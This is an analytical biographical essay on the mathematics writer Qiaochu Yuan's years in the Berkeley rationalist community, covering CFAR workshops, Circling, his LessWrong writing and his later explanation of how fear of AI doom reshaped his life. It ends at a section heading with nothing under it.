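# Qiaochu Yuan on AI doom and the psychology of the rationalist community

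## From mathematics to the fear of AI, 2013 to 2017

Qiaochu Yuan is a mathematics writer who joined the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The rationalists gathered around an online forum, LessWrong, to improve their reasoning. Many of them expect advanced AI to kill or permanently disempower humanity, an outcome often called AI doom. Yuan came to share that fear and acted on it, even leaving graduate school. He later left the community and became a critic of it.

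Yuan is describing a fear he had himself, unlike the many outsiders who have theories about why people fear AI. He also wrote a lot in public before he changed his mind, so readers can check his later account against that writing.

### The community he joined

LessWrong began as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement, as Han recounts in *Rat Traps*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started LessWrong in 2009, and his long series of essays, the Sequences, became the community's founding text. The essays cover biases, quantum physics and ethics, but Yudkowsky's main interest was the danger that a hostile AI would wipe out humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation he co-founded, studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong.

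Members of the same community set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley in 2012. It ran multi-day workshops on reasoning and managing oneself. CFAR later went quiet for about five years, then announced new pilot workshops in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*.

"Post-rationalist" is a loose label for people who came through the rationalist community and now give more weight to emotion, the body, relationships or spiritual practice. In *A Short History of Postrationality*, a member of a Berkeley reading circle recalls introducing the word to the group around 2014 or 2015. He says he regretted it almost at once, because it gave an excuse to people who had never learned to reason carefully. His circle complained that friends kept going through CFAR's training without their lives getting noticeably better. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* uses the label more broadly, for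 a Twitter subculture of disillusioned rationalists interested in ritual, meditation and Tarot. Yuan's later interests were similar to theirs, but when he described himself on LessWrong he mentioned only MIRI and CFAR.

### The January 2013 workshop

Yuan already had readers for his explanations of mathematics. He wrote a blog, Annoying Precision, and answered questions on Math StackExchange, a site where anyone can post a mathematical problem and others vote on the answers. He once said on LessWrong, where he posted as Qiaochu_Yuan, that writing on Math StackExchange was "if anything too easy and addictive". He didn't have to choose a topic, he knew exactly whose confusion he was trying to clear up, and he soon got thanks and upvotes for his answers.

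In January 2013 he attended a CFAR workshop at the invitation of Anna Salamon, one of its leaders. His report, *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop*, is enthusiastic throughout and makes many claims about feelings and bodies. He wrote that introspection is unreliable, so people have no direct access to their own motives, but they can learn about them indirectly. Someone who thinks they do X to bring about Y can imagine that Y has already happened and see whether they still want to do X. He had been treating his mind as separate from his body without noticing, and now thought this was a mistake. He also wrote that emotions were evidence about what was going on in his mind, and that people who believe they don't care about social approval are probably wrong.

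A commenter asked him to report back in a year, and he did, in *The January 2013 CFAR workshop* (2014). He wrote that the workshop had had a "large and persistent positive impact" on his life, but that very few of the techniques had stuck and many were a chore to use. The one technique he used constantly was the "next action", which means replacing a vague item such as "do my taxes" with a small physical step such as finding the forms and putting them on the desk.

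He thought most of the value came from the people. A short conversation with a former participant changed how he felt about food and exercise. He also stopped hiding behind the idea that he was good at mathematics and hopeless at everything practical. He gives the example of clearing a blocked bathroom sink with the handle of a plunger.

When a commenter suggested that Yuan had simply enjoyed the company of clever, like-minded people, Salamon replied that the change he described was the one CFAR was aiming for. She compared the techniques to a first programming language. Students learn its syntax, but they keep a way of thinking that makes the next language easier. Yuan agreed. Salamon also said that the change happened much more at CFAR workshops than when people spent similar time with equally intelligent company elsewhere, but she gave no figures. Yuan's own case can't show whether the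 workshop or the company changed him, because by February 2014 the workshop and the community were no longer separate influences on him. He noted as a caveat that he lived in Berkeley, had visited another workshop in March, went to the community's social events, and had taught at the July workshop and at SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers.

### What he wrote on LessWrong

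His most popular post from these years, *Privileging the Question* (April 2013), drew 223 points and 312 comments. Its title adapts "privileging the hypothesis", a LessWrong phrase for singling out one possible answer without enough evidence to pick it from the rest. Yuan argued that people do the same with questions. American media ask about gay marriage, gun control and immigration, and people reason hard about the answers without wondering who chose the questions or why. Attention is limited, so these questions take time away from better ones. He suspected that academics have the same habit, working on whatever interests their advisor or is easiest to publish. His remedy was to ask himself what he planned to do with an answer. He considered "nothing" a bad sign, though he made an exception for plain curiosity.

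For contrast, he named questions that many LessWrong readers would rank near the top. The first was what to do about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He did not ask how that question had reached the top of their list. His test would not have caught a problem there, because it weeds out idle questions, and anyone persuaded of AI doom has a great deal to do. A discussion group for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, later revived the post, *Privileging the question*, for its own readers.

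In July 2013 Yuan took up decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which was also one of MIRI's research subjects. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act *a* with the highest expected value given that it performs *a*. This value is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over the possible outcomes *o*, where P is probability and U is how much the agent values the outcome. Under causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what the act would cause.

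The smoking lesion is the standard example that separates causal from evidential decision theory. In it, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and nine in ten of them smoke, compared with one in ten of everyone else. A smoker picked at random then has a 90 per cent chance of having the lesion. A naive evidential agent concludes that it should not smoke, even though abstaining cannot remove a lesion.

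Yuan blamed the agent's handling of evidence rather than conditional probabilities. The agent treats itself as a random draw from everyone who smokes, which is a mistake because it knows that it is only considering smoking as part of a decision. He also argued that if everyone were a naive evidential agent who didn't know whether they had the lesion, no one would smoke. The people who produced the original correlation must therefore have been a different sort of agent, and the statistics about them don't apply to naive evidential agents.

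A standard repair, the "tickle defence", already existed. The agent first notes its own urge to smoke, after which the act gives it no further evidence. Yuan thought this hid a more general problem about which group an agent should compare itself with, and admitted he had no full solution. One commenter objected with a medical example. Patients on an HIV treatment may die more often because of differences in underlying health that the data may not record. The commenter said that a theory that uses only the death rate given treatment gets the wrong answer, and a theory that corrects for the hidden cause is no longer evidential decision theory. The objection has force because, although Yuan had shown that a careful agent would avoid the mistake, he had not shown how evidential theory by itself would make an agent careful.

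A year later, in June 2014, Yuan was more impatient with formal ideals. In *Against utility functions*, he proposed that people stop using utility functions when talking about human ethics. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, and a perfectly consistent agent acts to maximize the expected number. Yuan thought some readers took the idea too seriously. In the milder cases, they believed they knew their own utility function and said bizarre things about what it obliged them, or everybody, to do. In the worse cases, which he hoped were rare, they did the bizarre things. He also pointed out that LessWrong's basic writings on utility functions were meant to help people reason about the behaviour of AI.

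Several readers objected. One cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which any agent whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms behaves as though it were maximising some utility function. Yuan answered that the theorem was weaker in practice than it looked, since nobody knows probabilities exactly, can compute utilities in time to act on them, or makes one plan at the beginning of time for every contingency. Another reader replied that only an agent trying to calculate explicitly with its utility function would need to do these things, and that the theorem doesn't assume them. The critic was right about the mathematics, but Yuan was complaining about people who do try to run their lives by the calculation, and the theorem doesn't help them do it.

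### Three comments about arguments

His worry about people who follow an idea too far is even clearer in three of his early comments, which are short and mostly undeveloped.

In the first, Yuan defended people who find LessWrong too weird. Most people, he argued, live by habits and norms absorbed from their surroundings, which have survived a long process of selection and so are seldom obviously harmful (no culture advises people to put their hands in fires). Following them is a low-variance strategy because you may never be wildly successful, but you avoid many ways of failing. Practicing LessWrong-style rationality means questioning everything, including these norms, which is a high-variance strategy because whatever replaces them may be much better or much worse. Even people who are good at this kind of questioning can reason themselves into disaster, and joining a cult is the stereotypical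 example. He thought the ordinary aversion to strange ideas was probably reasonable for most people.

Yuan called the danger "memetic immune disorder", after an earlier LessWrong essay, *Reason as memetic immune disorder*. A meme here is any idea that spreads from person to person. The essay argues that societies develop blind spots that keep their dangerous ideas from doing much harm. A person who reasons away the blind spots may keep the dangerous ideas and follow them to their logical conclusions. One suggested safeguard is to pay attention when a conclusion feels repulsive.

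Yuan returned to the thought in *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a discussion of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain. A friend in business had complained to Alexander that job candidates lacked the basic skill of believing a valid argument, and had said that CFAR existed partly to find or create people who had it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided this would be a terrible idea, because a skilled arguer can make nearly any position look unanswerable to someone who knows less. In the reposted *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he explained that on ancient history he trusted professors of archaeology over cranks who write about Venus being a comet, however good the cranks sounded.

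Yuan summarized this by saying that below a certain level of rationality, believing arguments leaves you open to bad epistemic luck, because your beliefs then depend on which arguments you happen to meet. Yuan thought status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what you already think, protects against this.

Another reader soon pointed out that it must then be very bad to mistakenly believe you are above the level. Someone else wrote that what CFAR's admirers called taking ideas seriously is ordinarily called gullibility, and that a group selecting for it was asking for trouble. A defender of CFAR said in the thread that its purpose was to make people better at telling good ideas from bad ones, and that it also taught them to use their instincts. Yuan's two sentences also leave out that status quo bias protects people from true arguments just as well as from false ones.

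He called the third comment "very cynical". As a first approximation, he wrote, most people don't have beliefs in LessWrong's sense of the word. They mostly repeat words they have heard from people they like, and nobody should read too much into them. He advised asking what people do instead of what they believe. He argued that someone who focuses on religious people's beliefs may conclude that they are stupid and overlook that religious communities do better than atheist ones at several useful things, such as looking after their members and keeping a stock of ready advice for common situations.

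None of the three comments mentions AI, but their reasoning applies to the case for AI doom, a long argument for an alarming conclusion that few people outside a small circle accepted in 2013. By Yuan's reasoning, a newcomer who found the argument convincing had grounds to wonder whether he was competent to judge it and whether he was repeating the words of people he liked. The comments show that Yuan had the main ideas of his later criticism while he was still an enthusiast, and that he came to believe in AI doom anyway. They are not evidence for or against the argument itself.

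### Closer to the institutions

Yuan's list of posts on LessWrong shows none between June 2014 and December 2016, when he published a short tribute to the economist Thomas Schelling. That month, members of the community were debating CFAR's decision to concentrate on AI risk, which it had announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. CFAR, which had taught Yuan about next actions, now had the same central concern as MIRI. In May 2017 he advertised a CFAR workshop in Seattle run by newly trained instructors, including himself.

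On his profile Yuan called himself an "occasional volunteer instructor and mentor at CFAR". He also wrote that he was "trialing for the machine learning living library position at MIRI", a job that involved following new machine learning research and keeping MIRI's staff up to date. The profile is undated, and neither phrase means he was an employee. The trial does mean he was thinking of working on the problem full time.

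In 2016 the people behind Arbital, a site for collaborative explanations with roots in the rationalist community, asked Yuan to write about mathematics for it. He said he would think about it, but he never contributed more than a few minor edits. He later explained that he would have had to write for an abstract audience and fit his explanations around other people's. He said little of this at the time. He wrote that he had been worse then at noticing and expressing what dissatisfied him, and that he had felt a mild social pressure to be enthusiastic.

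## Circling, emotion and the limits of CFAR techniques, 2017 to 2020

In January 2018 Qiaochu Yuan was still recommending the kind of technique CFAR taught. In his post *Paper Trauma*, he urged people to use large sheets of paper as extra working memory. But he was already losing faith in techniques people apply alone, and giving more weight to emotions, memories and other people. "It's group rationality or nothing," he wrote in one comment. He credited much of what he had learned to Circling, a facilitated group conversation in which people report what they notice in themselves and each other in the moment.

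### What happens in a circle

The LessWrong user Unreal, who had done more than 400 hours of Circling, described the practice in a February 2018 post titled *Circling*. Usually four to twelve people sit in a circle, though two or fifty can also do it. They often start by agreeing on a few principles, such as "own your experience". A facilitator keeps time and opens and closes the session, but isn't in charge. The group talks about what it is like to be there together. In a "birthday" circle, the facilitator keeps bringing everyone's attention back to one person, and the others try to imagine being that person while noticing what it is like to try. An "organic" circle has no set focus.

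Unreal gives an example of a typical move in Circling. As she wrote, she noticed she was afraid that her readers would get bored or start judging her. In a circle she would say so, then ask whether anyone was bored. Her fear rests on an assumption about the others in the circle, who can correct it. She thinks she is most open to the answer while she still feels the fear, and this is much of her case for Circling as a training ground for rationality.

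A commenter who had experience with Circling described how a longer exchange can go. Someone reacts angrily to a remark, and the group asks about the reaction. Under the anger the person finds a fear of attack, and under the fear a conviction that they have no redeeming qualities. The commenter thought watching this many times teaches you about people the way watching carpenters teaches you about carpentry.

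Unreal didn't promise that a given circle would lead to any of this. She warned that people can get hooked on feeling connected, pick up false beliefs, or open up in front of a facilitator who can't handle what comes out.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Her post drew 275 comments. Yuan wrote in one of them, without giving examples, that much of what he thought he had learned over the past year about embodiment, human values and his own blind spots had come from Circling.

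Some readers thought the practice pressures people into vulnerability. One called it toxic and feared that potential friends would come to see it as essential to friendship. Someone objected that the sharing is optional in name only, that it suits people who are already secure, and that it can destroy coping habits that a fragile person depends on. A reader who had Circled at a CFAR workshop warned that people can seek status under cover of "just expressing feelings", and that the circle's norms discourage the group from showing disapproval, the usual defence.

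Unreal had already written that a good facilitator never pushes anyone to open up. Another defender compared Circling to sex, which can also do terrible harm without consent, and was happy to respect anyone's refusal but did not accept that Circling is bad for everybody. A reader who had seen "a bunch of circles" thought someone had come to harm in two of them. Yuan conceded elsewhere that unskilled facilitators can stir up feelings and leave them unresolved, and at worst retraumatise people. These replies are mostly about what happens inside a session, and do less to answer the worry about pressure to attend one, which depends on how a small community treats people who say no.

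Said Achmiz, a LessWrong regular, was concerned less about the danger of circling than about its benefit, which Achmiz couldn't see. One person replied by describing a 450-person conference they had organised with a friend when neither had any experience. The two could have failed badly, and they trusted each other afterwards because they had taken the risk together. Another person replied that most beliefs are nonverbal, so people need to engage with each other emotionally as well as verbally to correct them. A third said that such things are hard to convey in text and that Achmiz might have to try them. The conference story is a good argument for taking risks with friends, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a circle to do it, and being told to try circling gives a sceptic no reason to expect it to work.

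One practitioner estimated that their success rate at resolving emotionally charged conflicts over text rose from under 1 per cent to 80 or 90 per cent within about three months of starting Circling. This is only one person's estimate, but the outcome is measurable. Another participant, who had been in a birthday circle with Guy Sengstock, the founder of the practice, compared the experience to hypnosis, with tears, gratitude and a highly receptive state of mind. A trained Circler replied that nothing in the training taught hypnosis, but a facilitator could produce a similar effect without having studied it.

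CFAR had also spent time on Circling. A staff member later explained that many promising people around CFAR seemed bad at simulating what others were feeling. This seemed worrying partly because researchers' early hunches, like feelings, are often wordless. The staff member also admitted that CFAR had employed a few people who seemed to value Circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that felt "epistemically unhealthy".

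Someone else connected with CFAR argued that Circling teaches people to read others because it gives them feedback. If you guess that a person feels defensive, they can tell you that they feel righteous instead, and after 5,000 hours of this you should be better at guessing. A sceptic replied that the answers might not be reliable, that the skill might not carry over to ordinary life, and that nobody had checked whether experienced Circlers read people better.

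Vaniver makes the best case for linking Circling with rationality in *Circling as Cousin to Rationality* (January 2020). He had trained to lead circles, and he describes the practice as "multiplayer meditation". Scientists don't expect every experiment to confirm their hypothesis, but they keep experimenting because they expect to understand nature better in the end. Similarly, a Circler reveals a reaction without knowing how others will respond, and sees what happens.

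Vaniver explains the rules of Circling Europe, one of the main schools, as ways of keeping that information flowing. Participants say "I feel alone" instead of "you betrayed me", so that they don't get stuck arguing over whose interpretation is correct. They report what they actually feel, even when it seems unreasonable, and stay curious about people, who may work very differently from how they had assumed. Other members can also point out blind spots that someone meditating alone would miss.

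The comparison with science works well for a question like whether anyone is bored, but less well for why someone got angry. The main check on an explanation of anger is whether it feels right to the person concerned, and a false explanation can move a whole group. In a later review of his own post, Vaniver wrote that he had failed to deliver explanations he had promised, and that the pandemic had ended most of Circling's momentum among rationalists. According to LessWrong's summary of the topic, many members still find the evidence too weak to justify the admiration Circling gets.

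### The rider and the elephant

Five days after Unreal's post, Yuan proposed an explanation for quarrels like this one in *Are you the rider or the elephant?* (2018). He used a familiar metaphor in which the rider is the slow, verbal, deliberate part of the mind and the elephant is the fast, intuitive, emotional part. Many people he met at introductory CFAR workshops seemed to think of themselves as the rider and of the elephant as an annoying pet. Yuan identified mostly with his elephant and thought of the rider as "at best a helpful advisor". He suspected that his recent opponents identified with their riders and distrusted both their own elephants and his.

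When a reader asked him why he took the elephant's side, Yuan gave the example of meaning to work and watching television instead. He identified with the part of him that wanted something from the television and was suspicious of the part that wanted to work, because he thought its preferences mostly belonged to "Moloch", LessWrong's name for competitive pressures that push people into things nobody wants. He thought that parents, school and work teach people to identify with the rider. He didn't claim that people should obey every urge. He said that listening to yourself was a skill, and that a child ignored for years may ask for crazy things at first.

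Several readers disliked the rider and elephant metaphor. One argued that deliberate thinking relies on fast, unconscious processes at every moment, so the two can't be separate characters. Yuan agreed that the "elephant" was a mix of different things, but he still thought he was describing a real group of people. One of his recent opponents doubted that the theory explained their disagreement, and Yuan replied that he hadn't had that person in mind. Even where he was right about someone, he hadn't answered their objections, and Achmiz's question about benefits needs an answer whichever type of person asks it.

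A sceptic in the thread said that people often claimed to improve through such practices but showed no improvement the sceptic could see. If anything, the sceptic thought, they picked up bad habits, such as asking "what do you feel?" instead of reading the other person. Yuan answered that people go through an awkward stage when they are bad at this, that he was mostly past it, and that the practices had made him "stronger and more fun to interact with".

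An acquaintance agreed that Yuan had become more fun. This person knew of at least two others who had improved in the same way, and at least two who had become much worse company, probably for the same reason. The sample is tiny, and the acquaintance acknowledged that the overall effect might be noise. This account is the closest thing in the argument to outside evidence about Yuan, but it doesn't address whether he thought more clearly.

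### A Sunday of mathematics tutoring

*The Math Learning Experiment* (2018) describes an event Yuan ran that March to look at how emotions get in the way of learning. He gathered a group of CFAR workshop alumni and asked half of them to tutor the other half in mathematics or computer science. The tutors were to watch for moments when their students got confused, frustrated, anxious or afraid. The pairs chose their own topics, which included the Pythagorean theorem and proofs in linear algebra, and worked in three rounds of 30 to 40 minutes.

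He was mainly interested in what he called "trustworthy inside views", the ability to build a detailed model of how something works and act on it without deferring to others. He credited Yudkowsky and a few colleagues with this ability. They all had technical backgrounds, so he wondered whether learning mathematics in the right way could develop it.

He learned less about this than he had hoped. He had planned to move between the pairs and observe, but he kept arriving in the middle of conversations he couldn't follow. In the last round, he asked the spare students to each sit with a pair, keep track of the discussion and slow the tutor down if the student looked lost. People said this was extremely helpful.

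A discussion after the first round turned to definitions. Yuan wrote that textbooks present them as finished products, so a student can follow every proof and still feel cheated. Mathematicians work hard to find the right definitions, but students almost never get to practise inventing their own.

Yuan concluded that the rounds were too short and that he should try tutoring someone himself for longer. He expected the main effect on the students to be a feeling that they could learn mathematics after all. This was a guess, as he hadn't surveyed anyone. When a reader suggested a survey, he said he just hadn't thought of it. Another reader asked whether people who are good at thinking simply choose technical subjects. Yuan said he didn't hold his own hypothesis very strongly, but it was the one that gave him something to try. He also said his first CFAR workshop had "unlocked" him by showing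 him that he could enjoy thinking about anything the way he thought about mathematics.

### Old memories, meta-issues and the inner tyrant

Yuan later attended a workshop on the bio-emotive framework, a method of working through emotions. He used it to examine how a current reaction of his was related to an older memory. He had not thought much about memory before, possibly because Circling had taught him to concentrate on the present. He came to believe that when people aren't "present", they are often responding to something from long ago.

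Many people interested in such methods explain them by memory reconsolidation. According to LessWrong's *Memory Reconsolidation* page, recalling a long-term memory can make it open to change again, and some therapies may work by altering the feelings attached to a memory while it is in that state, though the page labels this second claim speculation. Patihis (2015), in *Let's be skeptical about reconsolidation and emotional arousal in therapy*, questioned whether therapists can apply the research at all, and whether strong emotion is what makes patients better. Yuan could still be right that old memories shape present reactions, but that wouldn't show that revisiting them helps.

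Yuan next asked why people find it so hard to examine these reactions. He found an answer in a comment by a coach, who used "meta-issue" for a habit of mind that stops a person from looking at their other problems. Some of the coach's clients wanted so much to be good students that they couldn't accurately report their emotions or progress. Others asked for help and then denied having any problems. Yuan said this matched what he had seen in himself and others in the months since the workshop. He described "towers of meta-issues", including some that keep people from noticing the meta-issues themselves.

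In a separate comment he described an "inner tyrant", an internal copy of the parents, teachers and others who made someone do things as a child. It suppresses whatever those people found unacceptable. Giving in to it works as long as it keeps life running smoothly. When that stops, other parts of the person may rebel, and any use of willpower then feels like giving in to the tyrant. Yuan thought he had been in this state for most of 2017 and 2018. He imagined a later stage of "internal leadership", but said he didn't know what that was.

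At workshops on authentic relating, a family of practices close to Circling, Yuan had seen groups keep intentions in a way that seemed to need almost no willpower. Someone asks whether everyone agrees to hold an intention, and people raise their hands and look around. Afterwards they remind one another of it and reward those who follow through. Yuan found this easier than forcing himself. But a group that reminds and rewards its members also makes demands on them, and he had traced the inner tyrant to other people's demands.

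Meta-issues also gave him a new explanation for his trouble with CFAR's techniques. He wrote that over the years he had become averse to every one he tried, so he never used them on his own, and he doubted that he was the only one. In his view, the techniques never "went meta enough" to catch meta-issues systematically. The inner tyrant could be one example. A method for getting your taxes done assumes that you want to do them and don't know where to start. If part of you is rebelling against being told what to do, it may rebel against the method too.

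His earlier writing only partly fits this account. In 2014 he complained that many of the techniques were a chore, but he also said he used the "next action" constantly. He may have come to dislike it later, but in that case "never" is too strong. His praise for his first workshop is easier to reconcile with the complaint, because he valued the workshop for changing what he thought he could do.

A commenter who had helped run CFAR's workshops later recalled seeing fewer people than expected make elaborate excuses not to change. The commenter wrote that this might be because participants mostly brought practical problems, or because the staff had missed the excuses. Another critic, whose view was closer to Yuan's, complained that CFAR's classes put people in an analytical frame of mind that gets in the way of processing emotion.

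Yuan relied on his own experience and on what he had seen in other people. This shows that he stopped using the techniques, but not that meta-issues were the reason. The techniques may just have been tedious or not very good. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to help people with their meta-issues and then see whether they kept using CFAR's techniques more than others did. This would be hard to arrange, because a person who reports no meta-issues might have one that keeps them from noticing it.

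## Why he gave up on the community and how he explains AI doom, 2019 to 2023

By spring 2019 Yuan had gone from doubting CFAR's techniques to doubting the community around them. In a LessWrong comment he called a "brain dump", he wrote that he had mostly given up on the Berkeley rationalists as a possible "village". He thought the people who had come there were "mostly selected for being bad at villaging", and he blamed this for some awful recent events, which he didn't name. He also thought something toxic ran deep in the community and had to do with how "the Mission" interacts with people's psychologies. He had little hope of showing it to even half the community, let alone fixing it.

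### The Village and the Mission

Both terms come from the post he was commenting on, Raemon's *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* (2019). Raemon, an organiser in the Berkeley community, wrote that people move there for two main reasons. Some want a home among like-minded people, which he calls the Village, and others want to help ensure that human values flourish, which he calls the Mission. He defines the Mission broadly enough to include helping anyone who suffers, but says the Village grew up around people who had noticed nobody seemed to be doing anything about AI.

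Raemon agreed that the Village was in poor shape. In ten years the Mission had built serious infrastructure, while few people had deliberately worked to build a home. Many who would have been best at running the Village soon joined Mission organisations. There also seemed to be a single status ladder, from friendless newcomers up to people who regularly dealt with billionaires, so someone who would feel secure in an ordinary town felt like a failure in Berkeley. Everyone was busy, and friendships need idle time. He admitted that the Mission "cannot offer psychological safety", because it involves telling people that they aren't good enough for a job or that their project is doing harm.

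These explanations could hold even if everyone in the community were good at living with other people. The Village can struggle simply because many of its best organisers keep leaving for Mission jobs. Another commenter pointed out that most settlements founded for one purpose, such as mining towns and garrisons, did not last long. Yuan's comment gives no evidence that the community had selected the wrong people.

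Others in the thread added support for his complaint about the Mission. One commenter worried that people who depend on the Mission for income may start to feel that it is good because it feeds them, and that an attack on it is an attack on their livelihood. The commenter thought the problem gets worse if their home and family depend on it too, and suspected that fewer than ten people in the community had the self-knowledge to avoid it. Someone else quoted the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who argues that groups united by a supposedly scientific belief have trouble revising it, because a member who questions it, even for good reasons, looks disloyal and may lose friends and job offers.

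Raemon called the worry the strongest argument for a village that isn't centred on the Mission. But he thought a community needs something to hold it together, and its members would become too attached to whatever that was. He had watched atheist groups fall apart because they offered nothing special. He proposed building the Village around seeking the truth, and making sure people could decide the Mission wasn't for them without feeling they had wasted years.

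One person who replied to Yuan roughly agreed that the dynamics he described were real and important, but said they weren't universal and felt less relevant personally. This person suggested that community members had competing needs, so what helps some may hurt others. That is compatible with Yuan's comment if he was describing a danger that affects only some members. It is hard to say how many, because people who are badly hurt tend to leave. A commenter in the thread made the same point about the community's winter solstice celebration, writing that it now seems perfectly normal because the people who disliked it have left or stopped objecting. Yuan has the opposite problem, since someone leaving the community is likely to hear more from other unhappy people.

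His comment gives his conclusions but very little of the argument. That February he had written a 20-page Google document describing in more detail what he thought was wrong with Berkeley, which he had shared with some people but didn't plan to publish. He invited readers to ask him for a copy on Facebook, though he said he might refuse. He later reported a fair number of requests, especially from community organisers, and a "pretty positive" response. This made him more inclined to write a public version, but he was wary of promising one.

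### What drives ambitious people

In another comment from this period, Yuan answered Raemon's question to LessWrong about how unambitious people become ambitious. He joked that it happens "when their pathological need to do something outweighs their pathological need to do nothing". More seriously, he wrote that ambition is fairly superficial and has deeper needs underneath it. He said some people want to confirm a story about themselves, such as "I'm special", while others want to be liked, want power over others, or chase fun to avoid feeling bad. He took these from the Enneagram, a popular scheme of nine personality types, and said there could be others.

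To find out which need is at work, he suggested watching what people do when they fail. If a project that was propping up someone's identity collapses, that person will probably look for another way to prop up that identity.

Yuan contrasted these needs with genuine compassion, the "cleanest power source for ambition" he had found so far. He was "quite concerned" that most of the ambition among rationalists and effective altruists came from somewhere else. He included himself, writing that for most of his time in the community he had been driven by wanting to confirm an identity and wanting people to like him.

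The admission is the best evidence in the comment, because he knew his own case well and the admission doesn't flatter him. He had less evidence about other people. He said he was relying on a lot of personal development work and on watching others, for example in circles, where he would mostly have met people who enjoy talking about their emotional needs. He also gave a second list of needs that hold ambition back, including the need to avoid criticism and the feeling that ambition is morally wrong, so he could explain any amount of ambition by picking a need from one list or the other. Watching how people respond to failure would test the theory, but he didn't report doing this systematically.

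Another commenter suggested that ambitious people are often stuck chasing something that can never satisfy them, and that other people benefit from this. Yuan, apparently in reply, said this was the kind of thing he had meant by a pathological need, and mentioned people obsessed with making far more money than they could ever spend.

If so, a bad motive needn't lead to bad work. A researcher who wants admiration may still find a way to make AI safer. Yuan's worry matters more when the useful thing is unpopular. Someone who mostly wants to be liked will find it hard, for example, to tell colleagues that a project they all admire isn't working.

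### What he told Bloomberg Businessweek

In an interview with Ellen Huet for her 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek article *The Real Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, Yuan described what the fear of AI had done to his life. Once he took seriously the idea that AI might end humanity within 20 years, he left his doctorate, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from friends. He said people in the community felt "cosmically significant", and that seeing the world this way distorts the "ability to care about anything else".

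AI may not be the whole reason he left his doctorate. In a LessWrong comment about commitment and follow-through, he wrote that he had little of that skill, had coasted on raw intelligence until about his second year of graduate school, and hadn't yet found a job he valued enough to commit to. Someone already struggling with a degree may find it easier to believe that the degree is pointless. Yuan doesn't say this happened to him, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about blaming the belief for everything that followed.

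The part about retirement is easier to check, because he had written about it five years earlier. In *A Sketch of Good Communication* (2018), the LessWrong writer Ben Pace complained that people worried about AI keep asking one another for their timelines, meaning their estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. Two people can name the same year for different reasons and then disagree about what to do. Pace called timelines "not the interesting question" and thought people should compare their reasons instead.

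Yuan replied that they were "the decision-relevant question". If the time left is short enough, there is no point in saving for retirement, and it may be wrong to have children. It even becomes worthwhile to take up skydiving or motorcycling, because people with less time left lose less by dying. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death shortens life by an average of 18 days for someone with 50 years left, but by less than four days for someone with ten. Yuan said he had been asking people for the last few years whether they were saving for retirement, to see who was "putting their money where their mouth is".

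This supports what he told Huet, since he connected AI with retirement before he became a critic. In 2018 he thought it was a good sign when people changed their lives to match their timelines, but by 2023 he was describing the same kind of change as damage.

Yuan said he chose his own timeline by which numbers felt right, and had never used a model to produce one. He compared this to the last step of Yudkowsky's advice to do the maths, then burn it and go with your gut, although he said he had skipped the maths. A critic objected that a number chosen this way would mostly reflect social incentives, since people's intuitions track those closely. Yuan replied that it mostly didn't feel like that to him. He would ask himself how surprised he would be if 30 years passed and everyone was still alive. He admitted that he had given no evidence for this beyond his own word, and he didn't expect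 others to take his number very seriously.

The critic, who posted as Benquo, then wrote that Yuan's comment helped explain why people see the rationalists as "just another apocalypse cult", and that leaders can win deference by convincing people that time is short. Yuan took this as an accusation that he was trying to gain authority over others, and said he didn't appreciate it. He also conceded that the word "the" had been too strong, and that timelines weren't the only question that mattered. A third person read the criticism more mildly, as saying that some people who talk about short timelines may be doing so partly for unconscious social reasons, and that Yuan may have intuitively picked something up from the people around him. Benquo confirmed this reading.

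In 2018 Benquo suspected that Yuan's social surroundings explained his beliefs about AI, and Yuan resisted that explanation. Later, in the comment on ambition, Yuan said that wanting to be liked had been one of his main motives in the community. This fits Benquo's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a person can work on a problem to win approval and still estimate its urgency honestly.

Yuan eventually changed his mind about timelines too. In a short remark, presumably about this exchange, he wrote that he was now a "lot more pessimistic about estimates being mostly just noise".

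### The account step by step

Yuan's explanation is scattered across these comments and the interview. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone meets the argument that AI may soon end humanity, and takes it seriously. Yuan states this about himself.
2. They turn the argument into a rough number of years left. Yuan states this too. He told Huet about a 20-year horizon, and in 2018 he described how he arrived at such numbers by feel.
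3. They stop investing in things that pay off later. Yuan states this about his retirement planning and, in the interview, his doctorate.
4. Their part in preventing the disaster makes them feel important. Yuan states that members felt this way.
5. The feeling meets needs they already had, such as the need to be special or to be liked. This is inferred. Yuan names these needs as motives for ambition, including his own, but the ambition comment doesn't mention AI.
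6. They find it harder to care about anything else. Yuan states this, and says that he drifted from his friends.
7. They come to rely on people who share the belief for friendship, work and a home. This is inferred from his complaint about the Village and the Mission. The commenter who worried about livelihoods spells it out much more clearly than he does.
8. Giving up the belief would now cost them all of these things, so they avoid questioning it. This is also inferred, and it is closer to Tooby's argument than to anything in Yuan's comments.

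This list doesn't include childhood or trauma. By 2019 Yuan was attributing many emotional reactions to old memories, and he had described an "inner tyrant" left by parents and teachers, but these comments don't apply either idea to the fear of AI. Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* comes closer to doing so.

Some of the steps he does state would make sense even for someone with no unmet needs. A person certain that humanity had 20 years left would be right to stop saving for a retirement 30 years away. But Yuan told Huet only that AI *might* end humanity in that time. Suppose a 40-year-old thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. She should still expect a 70 per cent chance that AI won't stop her from needing a pension, so it would be reckless not to save for one. If Yuan's estimate was similar, he went further than the argument justified,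 and something like the feeling of significance might help to explain why. He may also have thought disaster much more likely, or just have been young and bad at planning for old age.

### Harm, need and truth

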